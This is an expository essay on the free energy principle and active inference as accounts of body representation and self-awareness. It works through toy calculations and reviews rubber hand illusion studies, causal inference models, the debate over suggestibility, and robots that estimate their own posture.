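# The free energy principle as an account of body representation and self-awareness

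## What the free energy principle says, and what is meant by body schema and self-awareness

The free energy principle is a mathematical account of how living things keep themselves in the states they need to survive. According to the principle, an organism perceives and acts so that its sensations stay close to what its internal model of the world leads it to expect. The neuroscientist Karl Friston introduced it about twenty years ago as a theory of the brain, and he and others have since extended it into a claim about any system that holds together over time. Researchers who study the body and the self took it up because an organism that predicts its sensations has to predict the ones its own body causes, so it needs some model of that body. This raises the question of whether the same mathematics could explain why a hand feels like one's own, or how an infant comes to recognize itself.

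The vocabulary is a large part of the difficulty. "Surprise", "free energy" and "preference" have technical meanings here that differ from their everyday ones. The terms for the body and the self come from neurology and philosophy, where people have used them inconsistently for over a century.

### A sticker on the arm

A generative model is a probabilistic model of how hidden causes produce sensations. It combines a prior, p(s), the probability of each hidden state s before any observation, with a likelihood, p(o | s), the probability of each observation o given that state. *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors via Active Inference with Self-Prior* (Kim, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sticker on an arm. The sticker is the hidden state, and the agent's only observation is a pattern of touch.

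Suppose the agent assigns a prior probability of 0.05 to there being a sticker on its arm. Its skin sends a touch signal with probability 0.9 if a sticker is there and 0.1 if there is none, for example because a sleeve brushes past. The agent then receives a touch signal.

```
p(touch)           = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.14
surprise           = −ln 0.14 ≈ 1.97 nats
p(sticker | touch) = 0.05 × 0.9 / 0.14 ≈ 0.32
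```

Surprise is the negative log probability of an observation under the agent's model, not the feeling of being startled. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The last line uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior, which is still below one half because bare arms are so much more common than stickered ones that most touch signals are false alarms.

To get 0.14 the agent had to add up every way in which a touch could come about. Here there are two. For a small model with 80 parameters that can each take ten values, as de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, points out, the sum has 10^80 terms, roughly the number of electrons in the universe. No brain computes that. What it might do is hold an approximate belief, q(s), and improve it against a score that it can compute. That score is the variational free energy, F:

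```
F = E_q[ ln q(s) − ln p(o, s) ]

  = KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s) ] − E_q[ ln p(o | s) ]      (complexity − accuracy)

  = −ln p(o) + KL[ q(s) ‖ p(s | o) ]            (surprise + error of the belief)
```

E_q means the average under the belief q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero when the two are the same. The agent can compute the first line because it requires only p(o, s), the product of the prior and likelihood, which the agent has. The second line splits free energy into complexity, which is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy, which is how well the belief accounts for the observation. The third line shows that free energy is never smaller than surprise, because it equals surprise plus a term that is never negative.

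For the sticker, three possible beliefs after the touch score as follows.

| Belief that there is a sticker | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the prior, unchanged) | 0.00 | −2.19 | 2.19 |
| 0.32 (the exact posterior) | 0.37 | −1.60 | 1.97 |
| 0.90 (an overreaction) | 2.38 | −0.33 | 2.70 |

An agent that ignores the touch has zero complexity but explains the signal badly. One that becomes nearly certain explains the signal best of the three but has the highest free energy, because it has moved much further from its prior than the evidence warrants. Updating to 0.32 closes the gap of about 0.23 nats between free energy and surprise. We can check this in the toy case, but *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) notes that in a realistic model the agent generally cannot know how close its free energy is to surprise.

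Perception cannot lower free energy below the surprise of 1.97 nats, which depends only on the model and the observation. To go lower, the agent has to change the model by learning or the observation by acting. If stickers turned up on half of all days and the prior rose to 0.5, the same touch would carry only 0.69 nats of surprise. If the agent instead acts so that its arm no longer sends a touch signal, the new observation has probability 0.86 under the original model and a surprise of about 0.15 nats.

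Most bodily signals vary continuously instead of being on or off. They include proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat, breathing and hunger. Models of such signals usually assume bell-shaped noise and describe it by its precision, the inverse of its variance. *Active Vision in Binocular Depth Estimation* does this for a model of depth perception. Precision sets how much weight a signal or belief gets. With this noise, the part of surprise that depends on a prediction error is half the precision times the square of the error. If a hand appears 2 cm from where the brain predicted it, and vision has a standard deviation of 1 cm, the error adds 2 nats of surprise. With a standard deviation of 4 cm, the same error adds only an eighth of a nat, and the brain has little reason to revise its prediction.

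### Acting to meet a prediction

Active inference is the theory that perception and action both serve to minimize free energy. Perception does this through the updating described above. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2025) describes actions as fulfilling predictions of future sensations. On this account, the brain raises an arm by predicting the proprioceptive sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes contract the muscles until those sensations arrive. Predictions about internal organs work the same way, except that the reflexes release hormones.

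This leaves open which sensations the brain should predict. An agent that predicted only what was about to happen anyway would have no reason to move. Active inference therefore gives the agent a preferred prior, written p̃(o), a distribution over observations that it acts to bring about. Da Costa and colleagues call this an optimism bias: the model treats the sensations that the agent needs as more probable than they would otherwise be. The preferred prior has the form of a belief and does the work of a goal, which takes some getting used to. In most models a designer fixes it, for instance at a healthy blood sugar level or a charged battery. (Kim and colleagues' self-prior is a preferred prior that the agent learns from its own sensory history.)

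Choosing between courses of action, which the literature calls policies, raises another problem, because future observations have not happened yet and free energy needs an observation. So the agent scores each policy by its expected free energy, G. Leaving aside a term for the variety of actions that Kim and colleagues also include, it comes to:

```
G(policy) = −E[ ln p̃(o) ] − E[ KL[ q(s | o) ‖ q(s) ] ]
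```

The first term is low when the policy is expected to lead to preferred observations. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is how much the agent expects the coming observation to change its beliefs. A lower total is better, so a policy can score well if it is expected to produce preferred observations or to reduce the agent's uncertainty.

In the arm example, the agent now believes there is a sticker with probability 0.32. Suppose a designer has set the preferred prior at 0.05 for touch and 0.95 for no touch, and the agent can either wait for another signal or wipe the arm, which always removes any sticker. If it waits, it expects a touch with probability 0.36, which makes the first term of G 1.10 nats. It also expects to gain 0.33 nats of information about the sticker from the next signal, and subtracting this gives a G of about 0.78. If it wipes, the probability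 of a touch is 0.1 and there is nothing left to learn about the sticker, so G is about 0.35. Da Costa and colleagues convert these values into probabilities with a softmax function, which gives each policy a weight proportional to e^(−G), so the agent wipes its arm about 61% of the time.

If we weaken the preference to 0.3 for touch and 0.7 for no touch, waiting scores about 0.33 and wiping 0.44, so the agent leans toward leaving the sticker where it is and learning more. The skin, the sticker and the rules of inference are the same as before. Much of what an active inference agent does comes from its preferred prior, so we should ask where that prior came from in any such model.

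### Principle, theory and neural mechanism

The free energy principle, active inference and predictive coding involve different kinds of claims, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

The principle is the most general and the least testable. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) presents it as an account of what things must do if they exist, whereas many biological theories try to explain what things must do in order to exist. The paper compares it to Hamilton's principle of least action in physics, which provides what is needed to simulate the throw of a ball but doesn't explain how to throw one. It also says the principle is "not a falsifiable theory" of how things behave. A particular generative model, however, is falsifiable. If infants consistently reacted to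 stickers in ways incompatible with the numbers above, the sticker model would be wrong, but the principle would not be refuted.

In de Vries's summary, the mathematical argument starts by assuming that the system and its surroundings change under fixed forces plus random noise, that over time they settle into a stable pattern in which some states are much more probable than others, and that a Markov blanket separates the system from its surroundings. A Markov blanket is a set of variables whose values, once known, leave the system's internal states with no further information about the external ones. For an organism, it consists of sensory states, through which the world affects it, and active states, through which it affects the world.

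From these assumptions it follows that internal and active states tend to move toward more probable configurations, which is to say toward lower surprise. Reading the internal states as beliefs about the outside world is an extra step, and de Vries is explicit that the dynamics do not force it. (Critics have pressed on this step and on the blankets themselves.)

Active inference is a theory of behavior that can be held without the free energy principle. To separate the two, Kenny derives perception and action in discrete models from a single Kullback–Leibler divergence, using standard approximations from machine learning and neither the free energy principle nor expected free energy. The result differs from one version of expected free energy only by an entropy term. A successful active inference model of some behavior is therefore weak evidence for the free energy principle, since Kenny's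 agent would behave in much the same way without it. Da Costa and colleagues, however, use "active inference" for both a normative principle and a "process theory" of how brains might carry it out, and only the process theory makes predictions about neurons.

Predictive coding is one such proposal about neurons. Higher levels of the brain send predictions to lower levels, which send back prediction errors weighted by their precision, and the higher levels adjust until the errors shrink. According to *From Representation to Enactment* (2025), this is how predictive coding schemes minimize variational free energy. Other schemes also minimize it. For models with discrete states, like the sticker model, Da Costa and colleagues derive neural dynamics in which both the messages and the prediction errors differ from those in predictive coding. Failure to find predictive coding's error signals in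 the cortex would count against predictive coding, but active inference could still be correct.

### Body schema and body image

The sticker example took the agent's arm as given. With a more realistic generative model, the agent would also have to infer the arm's position and length, and which sensations come from it. The part of a system's generative model that represents the system itself is its self-model. Neurologists had a similar idea about the body long before anyone expressed it in terms of probability.

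Vallar (2024), in *Body schema and body image as internal representations of the body*, traces the word "schema" to the French physician Pierre Bonnier, who used it in 1905 for a conscious map of the body's size, shape and position. The version that lasted came from the British neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes in 1911. They concluded from patients with damage to the cortex that people build up "a postural model of ourselves which constantly changes", and that the brain compares each new posture with this model before anything reaches awareness. They proposed a second schema, of the body's surface, for locating touches on the skin. One patient always located a touched spot correctly but could not tell where the touched hand was. They also thought that the schema could extend beyond the skin, for example to the feather in a woman's hat.

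Later writers blurred this distinction. Paul Schilder, whose 1935 book made "body image" popular, used the two terms as synonyms, and so did several prominent neurologists after him. Many researchers now use a distinction made by the philosopher Shaun Gallagher. *An Overview of the Body Schema and Body Image* reports that Gallagher defines the body schema as a system of sensorimotor skills that works without awareness, and the body image as a system of perceptions, attitudes and beliefs about one's own body. For example, reaching behind one's back to scratch an itch uses the body schema, while thinking that one's arms are too thin is part of the body image.

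The best-known case in which the body schema and body image separate is that of I.W., a patient whom Gallagher and the neurologist Jonathan Cole studied. An acute illness had destroyed the large sensory nerve fibres below I.W.'s neck, removing all touch and proprioception there. I.W. learned to stand and move again, but only by watching the limbs and thinking about each posture. Gallagher and Cole concluded that the illness had damaged the body schema and that a conscious body image had partly replaced it.

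One patient cannot show that the body schema and the body image can each fail without the other, so Vallar compares two. G.L., who had also lost large sensory fibres, could not point to a cold spot on the skin when blindfolded, but could locate a touch in words or on a picture of a body. R.S., who had damage to the parietal lobe, mostly failed to notice touches but pointed to them at better than chance. The neuroscientist Jacques Paillard interpreted G.L.'s case as a failure of the schema and R.S.'s as a failure of the image.

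Mandrigin (2019), in *The where of bodily awareness*, objects that this reasoning relies on the unjustified premise that if a patient does well on one task and badly on another, the two tasks must draw on different representations. The brain might instead use the same information differently in each task. Some of the evidence is also less clear-cut than the textbook version. Two stroke patients, K.E. and J.O., made errors both when pointing to a touch on their own hand and when marking it on a diagram, and differed only in which task they did worse. Vallar also calls the boundary between body schema and body image fuzzy, and quotes a proposal to abandon both terms. The distinction between guiding movement and thinking about one's body still seems useful, but it is much less certain that the brain keeps a separate model for each, and a probabilistic account need not assume that it does.

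### Owning a hand and moving it

Body ownership is the experience that a body or body part is one's own. The sense of agency is the experience of causing one's own movements and their effects. The two occur together when someone lifts an arm in the ordinary way, and separating them takes a specially arranged situation.

Abdulkarim, Guterstam and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Substrates of Body Ownership and Agency during Voluntary Movement*, used a moving version of the rubber hand illusion, in which people feel that an artificial hand belongs to them. Their 29 participants lay with the right hand hidden under a cloth, looking at a gloved wooden hand 15 cm away. Levers under a small table joined the two index fingers, so the wooden finger rose when the hidden one did. The experimenters could lift the finger themselves, pull out a pin and delay the wooden finger by half a second, or turn the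 wooden hand around by 180 degrees.

When participants tapped for themselves and the wooden hand lay in a natural position, they tended to report feeling both that the hand was theirs (ownership) and that they were moving it (agency). When the experimenter lifted the finger instead, they still felt ownership but not agency. When they tapped for themselves but the wooden hand pointed the wrong way, they felt agency but not ownership. The half-second delay disrupted both feelings.

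The illusion took about 12 seconds on average to set in, whether participants moved their own finger or had it moved for them. This fits the idea that ownership depends on a match between what a person sees and feels, and agency on a match between what they intend and what follows. The separation is not perfect, though. *How Action Shapes Body Ownership Momentarily and Throughout the Lifespan* notes that passive movement produced a weaker form of ownership in the earlier experiments on which this design is based.

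### Being a self and thinking about oneself

"Self-awareness" has an even wider range of meanings. *Is the "Minimally Conscious State" Patient Minimally Self-Aware?* lists, among others, embarrassment in front of other people, the sense of one's own posture and movement, recognizing oneself in a mirror, and awareness of being aware. An infant or an animal could have some of these but not others.

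The mirror-mark test is meant to detect self-awareness in the third sense. It checks whether a subject touches a mark on its own body that it can see only in a mirror. Researchers disagree about how much passing the test shows about self-awareness in the other senses.

The broadest division is between the minimal self and reflective self-awareness. The minimal self is the basic experience of being a bodily subject, prior to any thoughts about oneself. *Concepts of self in dementia research*, following the philosopher Dan Zahavi, explains that when someone touches you, you are immediately aware, without having to work it out, that you are the one being touched. Many writers count the senses of ownership and agency as parts of the minimal self. Reflective self-awareness is the capacity to take oneself as an object of thought, as people do when they wonder what sort of person they are or judge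 how good their memory is.

Alzheimer's disease is the usual example of reflective self-awareness declining while the minimal self remains. According to *Self-awareness in Dementia*, people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's re-experience their own past less vividly, and the disease also affects metacognition, the ability to judge one's own mental performance. They still feel pain as their own and experience the world from their own point of view. The reflective loss is partial, though, since they often still know facts about their lives. The survival of the minimal self is also partly true by definition, because on Zahavi's account any experience has a subject.

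By contrast, a much older case could be read as reflection without a minimal self. In the early 1900s the French physicians Deny and Camus described a woman who said that she no longer felt her limbs, her head or her hair. They stressed that she had no delusions and that her intellect and insight were intact. She could reflect on herself well enough to report, with distress, that she had lost the ordinary feeling of having a body. A follower of Zahavi would reply that she still had a minimal self, because she was the one who missed the feeling. It is hard to think of anything a patient could say that would not invite the same reply.

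## Body schema and body ownership as inference from several senses

A theory is hard to test against a patient's description of having lost the feeling of a body. Experiments on healthy people are more useful because an experimenter can change what someone sees and feels, then check whether their sense of their body changes too. In most of these experiments, researchers study where a single hand seems to be, which matters for any movement, and whether it feels like the person's own.

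### Locating a hand

Suppose your hand lies on a table and a distorting lens makes it look 6 cm to the right of where it is. Proprioception indicates a position of 0 cm, with a variance of 4 cm², and vision indicates 6 cm, with a variance of 1 cm². If the noise is bell-shaped and you know nothing else about the hand, the best estimate is an average that weights each signal by its precision:

```
good light:  (0 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/1)  / (1/4 + 1/1)  = 4.8 cm
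dim light:   (0 × 1/4 + 6 × 1/16) / (1/4 + 1/16) = 1.2 cm
```

In good light, vision is four times as precise as proprioception and gets four times the weight. In dim light, where the variance of vision is 16, it gets a quarter of the weight of proprioception. The combined estimate is more reliable than either signal alone, with a variance of 0.8 in good light. In *Perception of Body Ownership Is Driven by Bayesian Sensory Inference*, Samad, Chung and Shams (2015) use this formula with an added term for what a person already expects about the hand's position.

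Minimizing free energy gives the same answer. For a belief centered on position x, the part of the free energy that depends on x adds up the precision-weighted squared errors of the two senses:

```
F(x) = ½ [ (0 − x)² / 4 + (6 − x)² / 1 ]
```

F is 18 nats if the brain relies on proprioception alone (x = 0), 4.5 if it relies on vision alone (x = 6), and 3.6 at the minimum, x = 4.8. A system can find the minimum without doing the division, by repeatedly adjusting its estimate to lower F. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.4, the estimate goes to 2.4, 3.6, 4.2 and 4.5, halving the remaining distance to 4.8 each time. Each adjustment requires only the two weighted errors, which is one reason predictive coding is an attractive guess about how neurons could do this.

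The 3.6 nats that remain at the minimum reflect the disagreement between the senses, which no single position can remove.

### The rubber hand illusion

Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen first reported the rubber hand illusion in 1998. The wooden hand with levers in the previous section was a later variant. In the original procedure, as Samad and colleagues describe it, the participant's own arm is hidden and a rubber hand lies in view, closer to the middle of the body. An experimenter strokes the index fingers of the real and rubber hands with paintbrushes, either in or out of sync. Slater and Ehrsson (2022) report in *Multisensory Integration Dominates Hypnotisability and Expectations in the Rubber Hand Illusion* that synchronous strokes produce the illusion in most people within about 10 to 15 seconds, and that most people do not experience it if the strokes are more than about 300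 ms apart.

Botvinick and Cohen measured the effect with a questionnaire and with proprioceptive drift, the distance the felt position of the hidden hand shifts toward the rubber one. Later researchers added skin conductance, which rises more when someone threatens a rubber hand that feels like the participant's own. Tosi, Kalckert and colleagues (2024) point out in *The rubber hand illusion questionnaire* that only one statement in Botvinick and Cohen's questionnaire is about ownership. Two others are about touch seeming to come from the rubber hand, but researchers tend to use the two kinds interchangeably.

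*Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia and the rubber hand* (Lush, Botan and colleagues, 2020) shows the size of the effect in 124 students who served as controls in a large experiment. On a scale from −3 to +3, their average agreement with the three illusion statements was 0.9 after synchronous strokes and −0.7 after asynchronous ones. The drift was only 0.93 cm and 0.38 cm respectively, although the two hands lay 20 cm apart.

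That drift is far smaller than we would expect from precision weighting alone. Samad and colleagues put the standard deviation of vision at about 1 mm and that of proprioception at 15 mm. Vision should then get more than 99% of the weight, and the hidden hand should seem to lie almost exactly where the rubber hand is. Part of the discrepancy may come from the test, since participants point only after the experimenter has covered the rubber hand. Samad and colleagues therefore treat drift as a recalibration of proprioception that persists after the rubber hand is out of sight.

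Drift is also a poor measure of ownership. The two correlated at only 0.38 in Samad and colleagues' data. Abdulkarim and Ehrsson (2015), in *No causal link between changes in hand position sense and feeling*, moved the hidden hand mechanically and concluded that neither causes the other. *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* (2025), a methods review, treats the illusion as a common test of whether the body schema can adapt. Drift may test this, but someone could revise their estimate of a hand's position without changing their view of whose hand it is.

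### What gives way, according to Apps and Tsakiris

*The free-energy self* (Apps and Tsakiris, 2013) gives the best-known free-energy explanation of the illusion. It starts from the idea that sensations don't arrive labeled as one's own, so the brain has to infer which object in view is its body. The best candidate is the object that most reliably produces sensations when something happens to it. Over a lifetime, people feel a brush when they see it touch their skin but not when they see it touch a table, and the simplest explanation of this pattern is that the skin is part of their body.

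When the experiment begins, the brain assigns a low probability to the rubber hand being "me", so it predicts no feeling of touch when the brush lands on it. But the participant feels a touch at that moment, at the matching place on their own finger. This produces a prediction error in the somatosensory system, which handles touch. Visual and tactile areas cannot account for the coincidence on their own, so the error passes up to areas that combine several senses, where two explanations compete. Either the seen and felt touches are separate events in separate places, or there is one touch, on one's own hand, in the place where one sees it. The single-touch explanation removes the error because it predicts that the seen and felt touches will occur together.

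During the illusion, the high-level belief about which object is one's hand changes, so that the rubber hand becomes more likely to be "me" and the real hand less likely. As evidence that the real hand becomes less likely to be "me", Apps and Tsakiris cite reports that it cools during the illusion and that its histamine response increases, as if the body were partly rejecting it. They extend the account to two similar illusions. People who feel strokes on their face while watching a stranger's face receive the same strokes start to see the stranger's face as more like their own. People who hear a stranger's voice in time with their own speech mistake it for a distorted version of their own.

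Apps and Tsakiris give no probabilities, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the prior probability that the rubber hand is one's own is one in a thousand, and that a felt touch coincides with each seen stroke with probability 0.9 if the hand is one's own and 0.3 if it isn't. Each synchronous stroke then triples the odds that the hand is one's own, and after seven strokes they are better than two to one in favor. At one stroke per second, this takes seven seconds, which is roughly how long the illusion takes to arise.

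The illusion is weak or absent if the object doesn't look like a hand or lies in an impossible position, which Apps and Tsakiris attribute to a low prior. But with the same numbers, even if the probability for a block of wood started at one in a billion, 19 strokes would raise it past even odds, and Lush and colleagues stroked for a full minute. Either the prior for wooden blocks is much lower than that or repeated strokes soon stop counting as new evidence.

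The competing explanations also leave out the true one, which is that an experimenter is moving the two brushes together. The participant knows this, and it predicts the synchrony perfectly. Apps and Tsakiris could reply that this knowledge doesn't reach the areas where vision and touch combine, much as knowing about a visual illusion doesn't make it go away. That seems right to me about illusions, but it fits badly with their claim that information from any system can explain away surprise in any other. They present this flexibility as an advantage over earlier theories, but it also makes it hard to say which experimental result would count against their account.

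Limanowski and Blankenburg (2013), in *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, add that the competition is "winner takes all", and that the brain's broader model of a single, unified self survives because the error disappears at a lower level. They also take the incomplete drift as evidence for probabilistic integration. This needs some reconciling with the winner-takes-all claim, because if the single-hand explanation simply wins, the felt position should move most of the way to the rubber hand.

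### One cause or two

Precision weighting always combines two signals, even when they are far apart. If the rubber hand were 30 cm away, the formula for good light would place the real hand at 24 cm, which is absurd. Before averaging, the brain has to judge whether the signals come from the same thing. Causal inference adds this step by calculating the probability that they have one cause rather than two.

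For the hand on the table, we can assume that one cause and two causes are equally probable beforehand, and that a hand is equally likely to be anywhere along a 60 cm stretch. With one cause, the two signals differ only through noise, whose variance is 4 + 1 = 5, so a gap of 6 cm has a probability density of 0.0049 per cm. With two unrelated causes, the visual signal could be anywhere on the stretch, so its density is 1/60, or 0.0167 per cm. The probability of one cause is then 0.0049 / (0.0049 + 0.0167), or about 0.23.

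| | Good light | Dim light |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate if there is one cause | 4.8 cm | 1.2 cm |
| Estimate if there are two causes | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Probability of one cause | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Estimate weighted by that probability | 1.1 cm | 0.8 cm |

The last row follows Samad and colleagues, who weight the two estimates by the probability of each explanation, so the drift can be small even when vision is precise. At a distance of 30 cm, the probability of one cause is almost zero in either light, and the felt position doesn't move. Dim light reduces the drift by giving vision less weight in locating the hand, but increases it by making it easier to believe that the hand in view is the hand one feels.

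Samad and colleagues' model adds the timing of the strokes to their location. In simulations, the model usually inferred one cause when the strokes were synchronous, but usually did not when they were half a second to a second apart. The simulated illusion faded as the distance between the hands approached 30 cm, close to the 27.5 cm limit in an earlier experiment. I think this match is weak evidence for the model, because the distance at which the illusion fades depends on how broad the priors are, and Samad and colleagues simply chose very broad ones. In the calculation above, for example, doubling the 60 cm stretch would double the odds of one cause, because two unrelated hands would be less likely to end up near each other by chance.

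Another prediction is that the illusion should occur without stroking if the real and rubber hands are close enough and proprioception is imprecise enough. Many researchers had thought synchronous touch was necessary. Samad and colleagues tested 84 students in four groups. Before any brush had touched them, 73% of those who saw a rubber hand agreed that it felt like their own. Students who were never stroked still showed some drift. Relative to its spread, this drift was about half as large as in the group with synchronous strokes. In a second experiment with 51 students, 88% of those who saw the rubber hand in a plausible position reported ownership. Students who saw it in that position also had a larger skin response to a threat with scissors than those who saw a rubber arm hanging from a shelf or no arm.

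### A test on individual judgments

These experiments compare groups, and many models could predict that one group will score higher than another. In *Uncertainty-based inference of a common cause for body ownership*, Chancel, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) instead fitted a causal inference model to each participant's answers. They screened 18 volunteers and kept the 15 who clearly experienced the illusion, since 20 to 25% of people don't. Robot arms tapped the rubber hand and the hidden hand six times over 12 seconds, and the participant then answered yes or no to whether the rubber hand had felt like their own. The taps were either simultaneous or 150, 300 or 500 ms apart, with either hand tapped first. Augmented reality glasses added 0, 30 or 50% visual noise to the scene. Each participant judged every combination 12 times, making 252 judgments in total.

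Participants reported the illusion in 94% of the synchronous trials and in about 20% of the trials with a 500 ms gap between touches. Visual noise made the illusion more common. When the rubber hand was touched half a second after the real one, reports of the illusion rose from 10% with a clear view to 29% with the most noise.

In the causal inference model, the participant perceives the gap between the taps with some error and says yes if the perceived gap is smaller than a criterion. The criterion depends on the prior probability of one cause and on how noisy the signals are, because an observer who can't measure the gap well should tolerate a bigger one. Chancel and colleagues' fits gave an average prior of 0.80 and timing errors with a standard deviation of 116 ms for a clear view and 178 ms for the most noise. These averages give a criterion of roughly 275 ms with a clear view and 415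 ms with the most noise.

The rival model, which keeps the criterion fixed, can also produce more yes answers at long gaps, because noisier measurements more often fall below the criterion by chance. But noise should then also make people miss the illusion when the taps are simultaneous. With the criterion fixed at 275 ms, the averages imply that yes answers to simultaneous taps should fall from about 98% to 88%, leaving aside lapses of attention. The observed rates were 93% with a clear view and 95% with the most noise.

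Causal inference fitted better overall, by 65 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models (95% interval 17 to 116). But the two models explained similar amounts of variation, with average pseudo-R² values of 0.62 and 0.60. A further analysis gave a probability of 0.87 that causal inference was the more common strategy in the population. Chancel and colleagues concede that participants might instead have learned a separate criterion for each noise level, but consider this unlikely because the levels were mixed together and participants received no feedback.

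The same people also judged whether the taps were simultaneous. When Chancel and colleagues fitted both tasks together, the prior for one cause was 0.83 for ownership and 0.65 for simultaneity, so people could notice a delay and still feel that the hand was theirs. The two priors correlated at 0.71 across participants. It isn't clear what the prior represents. Only one trial in seven was synchronous, so participants had not learned a value of 0.8 from the experiment. Chancel and colleagues suggest that it comes from everyday experience of seeing one's hand in that position, but say that beliefs about what the experimenters wanted could also have raised it.

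### Suggestion and expectation

That last possibility is the basis of the most serious objection to this line of research. Lush and colleagues argue that participants may work out what they are supposed to feel and then produce the experience, as people do under hypnosis. These participants would not be lying, because people who respond to hypnotic suggestions really have the experiences they report. The ability to produce such experiences, which Lush and colleagues call phenomenological control, is a stable trait.

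The researchers measured hypnotizability in 353 students with a ten-item scale and then gave them the rubber hand procedure. Hypnotizability explained 9% of the variance in illusion ratings after synchronous strokes and 2% of the variance in drift. It also explained 9% of the variance in ratings after asynchronous strokes, and 11% for a control statement about the rubber hand beginning to look like the participant's own. A more direct test, in which some students were told that asynchronous strokes would work best, failed because the instructions did not measurably change what the students expected, so the evidence for a causal role is indirect.

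Critics focused on the difference between synchronous and asynchronous ratings. In *No specific relationship between hypnotic suggestibility and the rubber hand illusion*, Ehrsson and colleagues (2022) emphasized that Lush and colleagues' own preregistered test had found no relationship between hypnotizability and this difference in the control group. The estimate was almost zero, although the interval around it was wide. Lush and Seth (2022) replied that reports of the illusion are still likely to be at least partly a response to cues about the experimenter's hypothesis.

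Slater and Ehrsson then reanalyzed the data from all 353 students. At every level of hypnotizability, synchronous strokes produced higher ratings than asynchronous ones. Among students above the median for hypnotizability, the modeled probability of a rating above 2 was 0.15 after asynchronous strokes and 0.50 after synchronous ones. Among the top tenth, it was 0.23 and 0.59. So synchronous timing roughly tripled the chance of a strong illusion, while being in the top tenth rather than just above the median raised it by about a fifth to a half. Adding the students' stated expectations hardly improved the model's predictions.

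However, synchrony could itself act as a suggestion. Before the procedure began, students in the control group tended to expect an effect from synchronous strokes but not from asynchronous ones. The stronger effect of synchronous strokes is therefore only weak evidence against Lush and colleagues. I find it more persuasive that the advantage of synchrony was about the same size in students who were easy to hypnotize and those who weren't. If the advantage came from suggestion, it should have been larger in students who respond more strongly to suggestion. The most natural reading is that suggestibility raises ratings for both kinds of stroking, and that the match between vision and touch accounts for most of the remaining effect.

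Some of the earlier evidence is more vulnerable to this objection. Participants in Samad and colleagues' study agreed that a rubber hand felt like theirs after only looking at it, and Lush and colleagues include illusions without matching touch among the findings that suggestion could explain. Physical measures don't rule out suggestion either, since hypnotic suggestion can change both skin conductance and histamine reactions. The way researchers ask about the experience can also affect the results. *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* describes a study in which people who went through an introspective interview reported more ownership, and showed more drift, than people who only filled in a questionnaire.

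Chancel and colleagues' result with visual noise is harder to explain this way. Participants can easily guess that a delay should weaken the illusion, but it's less obvious that a worse view of the hand should strengthen it. Their sample was small, though, and because they selected people who responded strongly to the illusion, it may also have been unusually suggestible.

### Free energy or Bayesian inference in general

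None of these experiments favors free energy over other kinds of Bayesian inference. Samad and colleagues and Chancel and colleagues both use Bayes' rule, not variational free energy, to calculate the exact probability that the sensory signals share one cause. With only two explanations and Gaussian noise, a system that minimized free energy would reach the same answer if its approximate belief could take the same form as the exact one, so data that fit the exact calculation would fit both. The comparison with a fixed criterion is evidence that people take uncertainty into account, which any Bayesian theory would predict.

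Apps and Tsakiris acknowledge that researchers disagree about whether predictive coding needs the free energy principle, or even Bayesian principles. Unlike exact Bayesian models, their own account predicts that neural responses to a touch should weaken once the brain can predict it. Brain imaging could test this by tracking activity in touch areas as the illusion sets in. Chancel, Iriye and Ehrsson (2022), in *Causal Inference of Body Ownership in the Posterior Parietal Cortex*, scanned 30 people during a similar detection task and fitted their brain responses to the causal inference model. The fit helps to locate the computation, but we can't tell from it whether neurons compute the probability of one cause by passing prediction errors.

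The free energy account would also gain support if people made the errors that approximate inference produces. For instance, a brain that could hold only one explanation at a time would produce either a large drift or none, whereas one that averaged over explanations would produce intermediate drifts. In Slater and Ehrsson's reanalysis, drift after synchronous strokes averaged 1.05 cm with a standard deviation of 3.02 cm, and the distribution was close to symmetric around zero with a longer tail toward the rubber hand. There is no obvious second cluster near the rubber hand, but a few pointing movements per person are too noisy to rule one out.

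### Robots that estimate their own bodies

Free energy is more useful when the exact calculation is impractical, as it is for a robot with many joints and a camera. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) surveys robots that estimate their posture by the nudging procedure described above. A function called the observation model converts the robot's belief about its joint angles into predictions of what the joint sensors and camera should register. The robot multiplies each prediction error by its precision and adjusts the belief to reduce the total weighted error. A further error term penalizes beliefs that change in ways the robot's model of its own movement doesn't predict.

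The designer can write the observation model by hand from the robot's geometry, or train a neural network to learn it from experience. Learning is especially useful for camera images, because nobody could write down how each pixel depends on each joint. The current belief tracks posture and the observation model contains the shape of the body, so together they do much of what Head and Holmes attributed to the postural schema.

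A robot of this kind should show proprioceptive drift. If someone replaced the camera's view of its arm with a picture of an arm 6 cm to the side, and the variances were the same as for the hand on the table, its estimate would move from 0 to 4.8 cm and stop there. We should be careful about reading much into this resemblance to human behavior, because any system that averages by precision will drift, and this one would drift too far to match people unless its designer lowered the precision of the camera. The robot also has nothing that corresponds to ownership, because its model doesn't include the possibility that the arm in the picture belongs to something else.

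Some robots in the survey come closer to addressing that question, because their designers wanted them to cope with broken sensors. The designers either set a threshold on surprise or let the robot learn how precise each sensor is. In the example above, 3.6 nats of surprise remain at the robot's best estimate, so it would treat the camera as faulty with a threshold of 3 nats but accept the picture with a threshold of 5. A threshold is a crude substitute for comparing one cause with two, since it doesn't depend on how well two causes would explain the signals. The survey also covers robots that use movement as well as appearance to distinguish themselves from others in a mirror.

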